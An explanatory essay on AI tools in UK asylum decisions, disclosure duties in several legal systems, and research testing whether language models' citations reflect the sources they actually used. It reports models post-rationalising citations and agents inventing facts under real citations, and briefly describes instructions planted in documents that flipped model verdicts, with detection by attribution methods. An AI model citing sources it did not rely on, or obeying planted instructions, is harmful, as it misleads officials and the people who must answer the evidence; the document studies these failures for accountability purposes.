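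The quality scores were also a crude measure. The Home Office compared the results of its internal quality checks on a sample of decisions from each group. *An inspection of asylum casework*, the borders inspectorate's report on the second half of 2025, found that senior caseworkers rated only 38% of the specialists' quality assessments satisfactory. The inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions reached the top two quality grades, against a target of 75%. These figures come from the year after the pilots, but a scoring system this unreliable could easily miss a moderate amount of harm.

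For policy search, the evaluation surveyed users but did not measure accuracy. Of the 39 users who answered, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately. A caseworker who reads a fluent answer without reading the note cannot know what the answer left out.

### After the pilots

All asylum caseworkers got access to the Home Office's policy search tool in July 2025 and its summariser in April 2026. By July 2026, Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries from live cases. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second review failed that review.

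The 22% and the pilot's 9%, which Open Rights Group contrasts, measure different things. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the current criteria from a freedom of information reply. A summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for understanding the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency with the transcript. Specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. The 22% could therefore include accurate summaries that specialists found unhelpful and miss some that omitted the applicant's torture, so the share with a serious omission may be higher or lower.

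The group also objects that 203 summaries is only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. But if the specialists picked summaries at random, 203 are enough to place the failure rate between roughly 16% and 28%. Having no check is a bigger problem than having a small sample. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the Home Office had stopped testing policy search altogether by August 2026.

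Ministers say that these errors cannot decide a case because caseworkers must read all the evidence first. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, repeated this in the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved were previously spent on the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read it instead of the transcript. This slightly overstates the problem, since people read a long document faster when they know what it is about. But caseworkers do have an incentive to skim. In the inspectorate's staff survey, 84% of caseworkers thought that senior managers put quantity ahead of quality.

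Applicants do not see what either tool produces. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, wrote in August 2026 that they are "not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims. In an earlier freedom of information reply, the Home Office explained this by saying that the summary is an additional aid and does not replace the transcript. Applicants or their lawyers can obtain the transcript and the recording and point out mistakes. They cannot check the summary, although no one is better placed than the applicant to notice if it leaves out an arrest, for example. The caseworker may also miss the omission, because the designers of the pilot version left out references to the transcript to keep the tool simple.

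In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), an opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, three barristers argue that this secrecy is probably unlawful. They think fairness entitles applicants to know that officials are using AI on their claims and to see the summaries it produces, especially the summary of their own interview. They base this on how serious it is to decide an asylum claim on inaccurate information, and on the principle of transparency, which they find in the common law, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the AI Playbook, the UK government's guidance for its own departments. The opinion quotes *Karanakaran* (2000) for the duty to consider all material evidence, but the case also supports the argument for disclosure. An English appeal judge said there that asylum officials may use their own specialist knowledge, which "must of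 course be disclosed". The barristers concede that there is no problem of overlooked evidence if a caseworker reads all the source material properly, so a challenge on that ground would depend on proving what the caseworker read.

No court challenge to the tools had been reported by mid-October 2026. Later that month, WIRED reported that the borders inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its inspections for 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) adds that the Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

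### Three rules for country reports

Australia once required officials to disclose country information that counted against an applicant. In *Ex parte Miah* (2001), a Bangladeshi man said he feared religious fundamentalists and that the government would not protect him. An election then brought a different party to power. The official refused him a visa partly because of the change of government, without asking him about it. A majority of the High Court held that this was unfair.

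Parliament largely reversed that ruling's effect the next year by making the Migration Act's procedures an exhaustive statement of the hearing rule for the matters they deal with. Section 57 requires the official to put adverse information to an applicant only if it is "specifically about the applicant or another person" and not just about a class of people to which they belong. A similar rule applies when a tribunal reviews a refusal. The duty covers an anonymous letter about the applicant but not a report on how the police in the applicant's country treat Christians.

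There are decent reasons for this exemption. The same reports come up in thousands of cases, and refugee lawyers know them well. Applicants know their own lives best, but they may know less than a researcher about how courts behave in another province. Sending every applicant every report would also lengthen waits that already last months or years. But the exemption can also deprive decision-makers of a relevant response. In *Miah*, the applicant might have explained that the new government was no more willing than the old one to protect people like him, which he had no reason to say before the election.

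In *Mancia v. Canada* (1998), Canada's Federal Court of Appeal addressed the same problem by making disclosure depend on when a document became available. The case concerned officials who assessed the risks facing people whose refugee claims had failed. The court held that these officials need not disclose public documents on general country conditions that were available in the refugee board's documentation centres when the applicant made submissions, because applicants could find these on their own. Officials had to disclose a document that became available later only if it was novel and significant and showed changes in the country that might affect the decision, so they did not have to disclose a new report that only repeated old ones.

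This rule is sensible, and software could apply part of it. A retrieval system can record when each document became public and compare that date with the date of the applicant's submissions. It could then flag every later document for the official, who would judge whether it was novel and significant. The judges in *Mancia* were thinking of a documentation centre with a known collection. The rule works less well for the open web, where a page can be public for years without an applicant having a realistic chance of finding it.

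American law divides the material differently. In *Castillo-Villagra v. INS* (1992), a mother and two daughters from Nicaragua sought asylum because they opposed the ruling Sandinistas. While their appeal was pending, the Sandinistas lost an election. The Board of Immigration Appeals took official notice of the change of government and concluded that the women had nothing to fear. A federal appeals court accepted that the Board could take notice of the election result without warning, since nobody disputed who had won. But the Board had to let the women respond before it decided whether the Sandinistas had really lost power and whether the women were now safe, because both points were open to argument. The women might have shown, for instance, that the Sandinistas still controlled the army.

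Other American appeal courts thought it was enough that applicants could ask the Board to reopen the case afterwards. The court in *Castillo-Villagra* disagreed, because the Board could refuse the request and the government could deport the applicants before the Board ruled on it.

Suppose an official finds a new report on an election that took place after an asylum applicant's interview. Under the Australian statute, the official can use it without telling the applicant. In Canada, the official would probably have to disclose it. Under the American decision in *Castillo-Villagra*, the official could rely on the election result but would have to hear the applicant before inferring that the danger has passed. Applicants can usually answer that inference best, so the American rule seems the most likely of the three to produce accurate decisions. It is also the hardest to administer, because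 someone has to notice that an inference has been made.

### When the search depends on the applicant

Officials have always quoted the paragraphs of country information they thought relevant, so the Australian exemption's assumption that this information is the same for everyone was never entirely true. A search tool makes it much less true, because the caseworker may see only the few passages that match a question about one applicant.

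Suppose a man seeking asylum says that police in the north of his country twice arrested him for being gay. One paragraph of the government's ninety-page country note says that police in the capital rarely enforce the law against homosexuality, and another says that police in the north use it to extort money. His caseworker asks the tool whether gay men are at risk from the police, and the answer uses the paragraph about the capital. A colleague handling a similar claim includes the word "north" in the question and gets the other paragraph. Both paragraphs are public and neither mentions the applicants. But the two caseworkers have different evidence, and neither applicant can tell which paragraph was used in his case.

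The first man would have had to answer all ninety pages of the note without knowing that the paragraph about the capital was the one that mattered. He could still have read the note and cited the paragraph about the north himself, and with a good lawyer he probably would have. The exemption rests on the assumption that access to a report is as good as knowing what the official took from it, which is reasonable for a five-page report but not for a large collection.

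A more serious objection is that requiring disclosure would hold software to a stricter standard than people. An official who read only one chapter of the note would not have had to disclose that, but would at least have opened the document and could have noticed the other chapter. The Home Office designed its policy search tool so that caseworkers still need to open the full note. If they read it carefully, the objection succeeds. The case for disclosure depends on how often they stop at the tool's answer, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

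GPT-4o's summary of the country note raises a separate problem. The note is public, but the summary is new text that no applicant could have found in a documentation centre. Under *Mancia*, a summary of an old note contains something novel only if it is inaccurate, and the official will not recognise the novelty without checking the summary against the note. The Australian statute probably does not cover the summary either. In *SZBYR* (2007), the High Court held that "information" does not include a tribunal's own appraisal of the evidence, and a government could argue that a model's summary is part of the official's appraisal. That argument would be strained, since the official did not write the summary, but no High Court ruling settles the point.

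The best solution is probably to keep the exemption for the reports and drop it for what the tool selects and writes. The applicant would receive the question the caseworker typed, the passages the tool found and its answer, which might come to two or three pages. Much of this record may already exist. Norris said in another written answer, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), that the department logs all questions put to the policy search tool and can audit them. He also confirmed that the department gives claimants no details of its processes or tools.

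Even two or three pages of country information may not help an applicant who has no lawyer and does not see why they matter. A simpler form of disclosure is to tell applicants which parts of their account are in doubt. In *SZBEL* (2006), an Iranian sailor who had left his ship in Australia said he faced persecution because of his interest in Christianity. The official who refused him a visa did not challenge his account of what had happened on board. The tribunal that reviewed the refusal rejected his claim because it found three parts of that account implausible, but it did not tell him at the hearing that they were in doubt. Australia's High Court unanimously held that this was unfair. Unless a tribunal tells applicants otherwise, they can assume that the issues are the ones on which the first official refused them.

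*SZBEL* requires deciders to identify the issue but does not require them to hand over a document. The man from the north would hear that the caseworker thought he could live safely in the capital. He could answer immediately, perhaps by explaining that his brother-in-law is a police officer there and has threatened him. No country note contains that fact, and he might not have thought to mention it otherwise. Deciders need not reveal their "mental processes or provisional views" as they go along. They only have to make sure the applicant knows which points may decide the case.

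This duty is important because caseworkers also search while writing the decision, when the interview is over and the applicant may have no further chance to speak. About two thirds of the time that policy search saved in the pilot came at this stage. A search this late can raise an issue that nobody mentioned in the interview, such as whether the applicant could move to another city. Caseworkers could run the main searches before the interview and ask about the results. If a later search raised a new issue, they could put it to the applicant in a short letter before deciding. This would use some of the 37 minutes saved, but only in those cases.

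### What a summary can protect

The need for secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the output of the Home Office tools from applicants. The country notes are already public, and the interview summaries describe what applicants told the department. The Home Office has refused to publish the summariser's instructions because of concerns about cyber security and abuse of the system, but it could keep the instructions secret and still show applicants the summaries.

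Some evidence needs protection because informants may stop coming forward if the people they accuse can learn their names. In *Applicant VEAL*, the person who wrote a letter accusing the Eritrean man had asked for secrecy, so the High Court required the tribunal to disclose only the substance of the allegations.

In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered how much detail foreign terrorism suspects needed to challenge their detention by the UK on partly secret evidence. It gave the example of an allegation that a suspect attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates. The suspect could offer an alibi without knowing who made the allegation, but could not effectively answer a general claim of involvement in terrorism. Britain's highest court applied this reasoning later that year in *AF (No 3)*, a case about curfews and similar restrictions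 on terrorism suspects. It held that the suspects must receive enough detail about the allegations to give effective instructions to a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence but usually cannot discuss it with them.

The same test applies to Paul Harris. It would be useless to tell him "We have information that raises doubts about your character". If he were told "A court convicted you in 2019 of assaulting a passenger", he could say that it was someone else, and naming the court would let him prove it. Neither statement needs to name a source.

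A summary protects the source less well when only a few people know the facts. If an informant reports what a man said at a family dinner, disclosing the date of the dinner would show the man that one of the guests was the informant. Removing the date would protect the informant but make it harder for the man to show that he was abroad that week. No wording avoids this conflict, so someone has to decide which risk matters more. The consequences for the person affected usually count heavily. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused to extend the *AF (No 3)* rule to an immigration officer who was suing for discrimination after losing his security clearance. A person who faces deportation to a country that tortures its opponents has a much stronger claim to know the details.

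Summaries also make it hard to challenge a source's motives. The Eritrean applicant could deny working for the government, but he could not show that the letter came from someone with a grudge against him unless he guessed who had written it. The tribunal knew the writer's name, but not what the applicant could have said about that person. It could have reduced the unfairness by asking him, without naming the informant, whether anyone had a reason to make false allegations against him.

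A language model could speed up the slow work of removing identifying details from thousands of documents to write these summaries, but the affected person cannot compare a summary with a document that the government is withholding. If the model changed "heard" in an informant's letter to "saw", the person would prepare an answer to the wrong allegation, and nobody at the hearing might realise it. Someone independent who has read the original would have to check each summary before it went out. A special advocate could do this in a national security case, but an ordinary asylum applicant does not have one.

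## Testing whether a cited source was used

Suppose the council sends Paul Harris only the documents that its draft cites. The draft cites his driving record and a passenger's complaint about a late pickup, but not the newspaper article about the other Paul Harris that tipped the model towards refusal. He answers the complaint, but the council still refuses him, and he does not know why. A list of citations discloses the evidence only if it contains exactly the documents that influenced the model. Researchers have begun to test whether models' citations meet this condition.

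### Correct citations and faithful ones

Most evaluations check citation correctness, which is whether a cited source supports the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguished this from citation faithfulness, which is whether the model used the source to produce the statement. In their example, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the answer came from that document. The model may have written "Berlin" from memory and then attached a passage that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. A careful reader would notice if the attached document were about Berlin's nightlife, but couldn't detect post-rationalisation when the document supports the answer, because a faithful answer would look the same.

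Under their formal definition, a citation of document *a* for statement *s* is faithful if *a* was among the retrieved documents, *a* supports *s*, and *a* causally affected *s*. A faithful citation must therefore also be correct. But for someone who has to answer the evidence, the causal condition matters even when the document does not support the statement. The newspaper article does not support the statement that the applicant has a conviction for assault, because it is about someone else. It is still the document Harris most needs to see, because it caused the statement.

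Some systems write an answer first, then search separately for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations are unfaithful by design, since the model wrote the answer before the system chose the sources. A council can find out whether its software works this way by asking the supplier how it produces citations. If the model writes the citations as it writes the answer, they may be faithful, but it takes an experiment to find out.

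### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for retrieval. They copied short phrases from the model's answers into other documents and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. They did not measure how often the model would have cited those documents anyway.

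Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison in September. Their planting probe has three steps.

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A script copies four consecutive words from one of those sentences to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it. The passage that the model did cite stays where it was.
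3. The model answers again, and the script checks whether the matching sentence now cites the doctored passage.

In one run, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The script then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

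To find out how much of this the planted words cause, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

In their main test, the script adds the words to a passage that the retriever returned and the model ignored. Removing the words restores the original input exactly. The model ran in a mode that always gives the same output for the same input, so it would ignore the passage again, and the second term must therefore be zero.

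They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three search agents that other teams had trained from it. Those teams used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and based the reward mainly on whether the final answer was correct. All four models share the same base, so the differences between them come from the later training. The table shows the percentage of claims for which each model moved its citation to the planted passage. The first three sets of questions draw on Wikipedia and the last on other web pages.

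| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training for correct answers brought no improvement. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely. The only statistically clear difference was that R-Search did three points worse than the base model on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan convincingly attribute the lack of improvement to the reward, which never depended on the citations and so did not penalize wrong ones. But they gave the agents five fixed passages and did not let them search, so the result may not hold for agents doing their own research, whose citation errors are a separate problem.

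The comparison run also showed that a second version of the probe gave a misleading result. In this version, the script planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. When the script counted any citation of that passage, the rate was 79 to 90%, which could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalisation. Suppose the first answer cites passage 2 for one sentence and passage 4 for the next, and the script plants words from the first sentence in passage 4. The new answer is likely to cite passage 4 anyway, because the model still needs it for the second sentence. Without any planting, the rate is 100%, since the script chose only passages that the model had cited. Subtracting this baseline gives a negative effect, between −10 and −21 points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the effect was 11 to 20 points,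 though only one of the four datasets had enough questions for a firm figure.

Command R+ scored 57% on relevant but ignored documents, while the smaller models scored between 3 and 19%. A missing control does not explain this gap, because taking the phrase out of such a document restores the original input in that experiment too, so the control should be close to zero. The gap may come from the model, the choice of phrases, or Wallat and colleagues counting only the answers in which the phrase reappeared, so it is not good evidence that larger models cite less faithfully.

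Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but their probe can't establish this. It measures how easily someone can move a citation by tampering with a passage. The model may well have used the article about Ledger in the first run, when nobody had tampered with the cartoon passage. A citation that doesn't move may also be unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more innocent explanation, which is that the doctored passage does contain the planted words and the model was told to answer from the passages. In the Joker example, the four planted words break off before naming the role, so they are poor support for a claim about who plays him, but nobody has checked by hand how many of the other cases are like this.

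On either reading, the citation depended on the wording, and council files contain a lot of repeated wording. A clerk may have forwarded the newspaper article with a note such as "taxi driver convicted of assaulting a passenger, see attached". If the draft cites the note, Harris receives one line with no age, address or court name, and the article that would let him prove the mistake stays in the file.

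### Matching names

If a model chooses its sources partly by matching text, four copied words could change which source it cites. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching to look for such a process inside Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

Van Dort and Heuss ran each question twice, with different documents. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", one run included the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other included a sentence of the same form about something else. They told the model to cite the document only if it used the document. After writing the answer, the model either opened a square bracket to begin a citation or ended the sentence with a full stop. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word. Van Dort and Heuss copied activations from one run into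 the other, one location at a time, and measured how much each copy changed how strongly the model favoured the bracket over the full stop. A score of 1 meant the copy reproduced the whole difference between the runs, and 0 meant it had no effect.

The word "Uganda" in the question was one influential location. The question was identical in both runs, so the activations there could differ only because of the document that came before. Copying them between the runs was enough to restore the citation or break it. The model seems to mark names in the question that also appeared in the document, and later layers seem to use the mark to determine whether to cite. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, which is surprising if the citation is meant to record where the answer came from.

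The researchers also restored more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening the relevant components by a fifth, which barely affected the answers. This is good evidence that matching names helps cause the model to cite a document, at least in one small model reading one-sentence documents. It is less clear that the matching is only a shortcut. In these pairs, the relevant document shared the name in the question and the irrelevant one did not, so a model that checked relevance properly might have produced a similar pattern. Testing a sentence that names Uganda without giving its capital would distinguish the two explanations. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not establish whether it used the document to answer.

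The only link between Harris and the newspaper article is also a shared name. If a model cites sources by matching names, its citation of the article is not evidence that it checked his identity.

An official might ask the model whether it used the article. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied such replies in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a simple factual question, and then had to say whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Deleting or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its reply about the source. Replacing the model's stored internal state for the question and answer with the state from another run always changed that reply. The reply therefore depends on information the model stored while answering, and is more than a guess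 based on rereading the document.

That is encouraging, but the trace may record only that a useful document was available, not that the model relied on it. The researchers also kept only runs in which the model first gave the expected answer and reply, so the experiment does not show how often such replies are accurate. An official could treat such a reply as a reason to look at the article again, but not as proof that the article had no influence.

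### Results on larger models

There is less direct evidence about the much larger models that now draft real decisions. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open models on legal questions, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They told the models to name the legal authority behind each verdict, then changed the authority while keeping the facts the same. In the human rights cases, for example, they asked whether the facts breached Article 8 of the European Convention (private life), and then whether the same facts breached Article 3 (torture).

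The models named the authority they were asked about in 67 to 100% of answers, but their verdicts changed much less reliably. On this pair of articles, the six smaller models changed their verdict in 31 to 59% of cases and the 70-billion-parameter model in 40%. An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may breach both articles or neither. A fairer test used twelve confidentiality agreement cases in which changing the clause changed the correct answer. Six models changed their verdict in 50 to 67% of these cases. Some of the missed changes must be ordinary mistakes, because these models answered only 58 to 77% of the contract questions correctly.

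Model size did not consistently predict how often a model changed its answer. The largest model changed its answer most often, in 77% of cases, when deciding whether a US Supreme Court opinion fell under a given subject, but it did not stand out on human rights. Each comparison used thirty cases, so these percentages are rough.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a "citation faithfulness" of 0.417 for a more recent commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on scientific questions, against 0.758 for a system that checks and corrects its citations. But this metric measures correctness, meaning whether the text of the supplied sources supports the answer, so a score for whether a more recent commercial model used its sources is still missing. GPT-5.5 may have scored badly because it added things it knew from training or because it cited carelessly, and the metric cannot distinguish the two.

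The best models of late 2026 are more capable than any of these and may cite more faithfully. A council should test this rather than assume it, because three agents trained to answer correctly cited no more faithfully than the model they came from.

### Removing the source

A council can also measure a source's influence without relying on the model's citations, by removing the source from the model's input and seeing how the output changes. This produces an attribution score. In the simplest version, called leave-one-out, the software removes one source at a time and keeps everything else. If the probability of refusal is 0.9 with the newspaper article and 0.1 without it, the article scores 0.8.

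A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so software with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to write "refuse" without running it hundreds of times.

Leave-one-out needs a separate run for each source, which is expensive if every sentence counts as one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a cheaper method. Their software tosses a coin for each sentence in the input to decide whether to keep it. It then calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same statement from what remains, and repeats this with fresh coin tosses, perhaps 32 times. Finally, it fits a linear equation to the results:

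predicted score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is 1 if the software kept that sentence and 0 if it removed it, and each weight *w* is the sentence's attribution score. The equation predicts the logit of the probability, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a linear equation can produce values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, which is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

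Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish *contributive* attribution, which identifies the sources a model used, from *corroborative* attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement. In tests on two small models, a contributive method using 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives, including scores based on the model's attention weights, which show how strongly it links one word to another. If a model misreads a document, a search for support may find nothing, but a contributive method should identify the misread document, which is the kind people most need to answer.

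The same method can detect sabotage. A rival driver might publish a web page with an instruction to reject Harris's application. Sadhu and colleagues tested five small models by adding to the facts of a case a fake official note with an instruction to find a violation, and between 18 and 41% of verdicts changed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions like these in documents and found that ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

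### Two reports of one trial

Suppose the system retrieves two newspaper reports of the other Paul Harris's trial. The probability of refusal is 0.1 with neither report in the input, and 0.9 with either one or both.

When the first report is removed, the probability of refusal is still 0.9, because the second report contains the same information. The same happens when only the second is removed. Each report therefore gets a leave-one-out score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and appears to have had no influence, even though together they raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

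An AI system's decision can stay the same when either of two reports is removed, but change when both are removed. Rerunning the system without one report at a time would then suggest that neither made a difference, although together they did. This weakens the defence that a report hidden from the affected person made no difference to the decision.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of cooperation, deals with this by considering every order in which the sources could arrive. If the first report arrives before the second, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and earns 0.8. If it arrives after the second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average, (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4, and the second report also gets 0.4. In general, with *n* sources and *v*(*S*) as the probability of refusal when the model sees only the set of sources *S*, source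 *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds when it arrives.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, which *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies to documents. One is that the scores add up to the total effect, here 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Another is that documents that contribute equally to every combination get equal scores. Leave-one-out also gave the two reports equal scores, but its scores didn't add up to 0.8. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of AI agents. When every agent had an identical copy,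 removing one made no difference because its copy could do the work.

ContextCite's regression also gives each report 0.4 in this example, if it works with plain probabilities and sees all four combinations. But the fit is poor. The equation predicts a probability of 0.3 with neither report, when the true figure is 0.1, and an impossible 1.1 with both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that their method may break down when many sources contain the same information, and the scores get worse as the copies multiply. An agent that found five reports of the trial would produce these scores for each report:

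| Reports of the same trial | Leave-one-out | Regression on plain probabilities | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The regression score falls so fast because a report makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in one combination out of 16. In practice, the score could be even lower. All five reports are missing in only one combination out of 32, and there is about a 36% chance that 32 random runs don't include it. If they don't include it, the software would find that none of the reports had any influence.

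Even the Shapley value can mislead here. If the council disclosed only sources that scored above 0.2, Harris would receive the report when there was one copy and nothing when there were five. Treating all the reports of one trial as a single source and removing them together fixes this, and gives 0.8 by any of the three methods. This depends on recognising that the reports describe the same event. Software can group texts with similar wording fairly well, but it may miss a council memo that mentions the conviction in passing. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for one query are likely to overlap, so the problem of duplicates will be common.

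### Costs and blind spots

An exact Shapley calculation needs a result for every combination of sources. Five sources have 32 combinations, but twenty have more than a million, so researchers rely on shortcuts. *TracLLM* (2025) describes adding the sources in a random sample of the possible orders and averaging what each source adds. *MaxShapley* (2025) splits the answer into key points and has a language model score how well each source supports each point, after which the Shapley values are quick to compute. This method takes little computation because it scores support, so a document that the model never used could still score well. That may be fine for paying publishers, but it would not help Harris find out what influenced the council's draft.

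ContextCite costs about 32 times as much as writing the original answer, although its runs can be done in parallel. If a draft costs the council ten pence, the scores cost £3.20, which is a small amount to spend on a decision about someone's livelihood. The cost is much higher for an agent that has read two hundred pages over forty searches. The software's designers would also have to decide whether to let the agent search again after each page is removed, since it might have searched for different things without that page.

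Leave-one-out scoring may come to require less computation. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that software can estimate all the leave-one-out scores at once, using a number of runs that depends on how much error the user will accept, not on the length of the input. The proof assumes that the model's output changes smoothly as the software gradually turns down parts of the input, and they tested this only on a model with one billion parameters. A faster method would still give each of the two trial reports a score of 0, because that is the correct leave-one-out score. However, they note that their method can remove groups of words together, so it could treat the two reports as one source.

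If a model learned a fact in training, removing a document that contains it may not change the model's answer. More computing does not solve this problem of parametric knowledge. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared each method's ranking of the sources before and after training the model on some of the same material. They argue that a source that helps answer the question should keep its rank, but on one model the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They also tried and failed to use the attribution scores to identify which information the model already had.

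If the model would have said the same thing without the document, a score near zero accurately predicts the effect of removing it. But that score doesn't show that the document is irrelevant or that the person has nothing to answer. This misreading is a minor risk for Harris, because a model is unlikely to have learned much about an obscure taxi driver. It is a bigger risk in asylum cases, because models are trained on a great deal of text about most countries. A Home Office note might score close to zero because the model had already learned the same claim from another source, and the applicant would still need to rebut it.

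Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that ContextCite can also fail to trace a conclusion to its source. Suppose a draft contains the sentences "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite can trace the first sentence to a document. When it examines the second, it leaves the first in place, so the model can work out the age without the document, and ContextCite identifies no source. The same can happen when a draft refusal states that the applicant has a conviction for assault and then concludes that he is not a fit and proper person. If the council tests only the conclusion, the software may find that no source mattered. The council would have to measure the sources' effect on the recommendation from the start, before the model has written any reasons.

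A council that rents a closed model over the internet may be unable to use ContextCite, which requires the probability of a particular piece of text, or activation patching, which requires the model's internal numbers. It can still remove a document and run the case again. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports tests of this sort on closed models, using only prompts. The researchers blanked out one step at a time in medical reasoning and checked whether the model's answer changed. Counting outcomes is less precise than reading probabilities. With fifty runs with the document and fifty without, a council would easily notice refusals falling from 90% to 10%, but a fall from 90% to 80% could be chance. The company that runs the model has the probabilities and could supply scores based on them, and a public body could require this in the contract.

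Most of these weaknesses do less harm if the council uses the scores to order the documents it sends than to choose which to send. The Australian duty covers the trial reports whatever their score. But scoring the reports as a group would put them at the top of a pile of two hundred pages, where Harris would see within a minute that the convicted man was twelve years older.

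## Recording what an AI agent read

A council can put the trial reports at the top of Harris's pile only if its software saved the documents it retrieved. Saving them is easy for a basic RAG system, which searches only once. An agent may open hundreds of pages, pass notes about them from one model to another, and cite only a handful in the draft. A mistake in the draft may come from a page the agent read several steps earlier.

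### Tracing a mistake to its stage

Deep research systems are agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines the three that led a public ranking of open-source systems in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each divides the work among sub-agents. A searcher finds pages and reduces them to extracts or summaries, a researcher turns these into notes, and an orchestrator assigns the tasks, collects the notes and writes the final report. AI-Q and MS-Agent use their strongest model as the orchestrator and cheaper models for most of the reading.

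Checking whether citations are correct can reveal a bad citation, but not which sub-agent caused it. Hirsch and colleagues instead compared each sub-agent's output with the material it had received. For every sentence in the final report that needed a supporting citation but lacked one, their software started with the orchestrator and worked backwards.

1. A language model, GPT-5 mini, looks in the orchestrator's input for passages that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it, the orchestrator added something, and the software records a hallucination.
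2. If they do support it, the software sets aside any passages that had no citation and checks whether the rest are enough. If not, the orchestrator relied on uncited material.
3. The software then checks whether the orchestrator kept the citations it needed, dropped some, or dropped them all.
4. If the orchestrator passes every test, the software repeats them on the sub-agent that wrote the supporting passage. It continues until it finds a fault or reaches an original web page.

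In one AI-Q run, a search service summarised several pages about the US Space Force's work near the Moon. The summary included a commitment to share tracking data with NASA and others that none of the pages mentioned. The researcher agent copied the commitment into its notes and attached the URLs of real articles. The orchestrator agent then repeated it in vaguer words with three citations. Both agents had reported their input accurately, so the only way to find where the commitment was made up was to trace it back to the search service.

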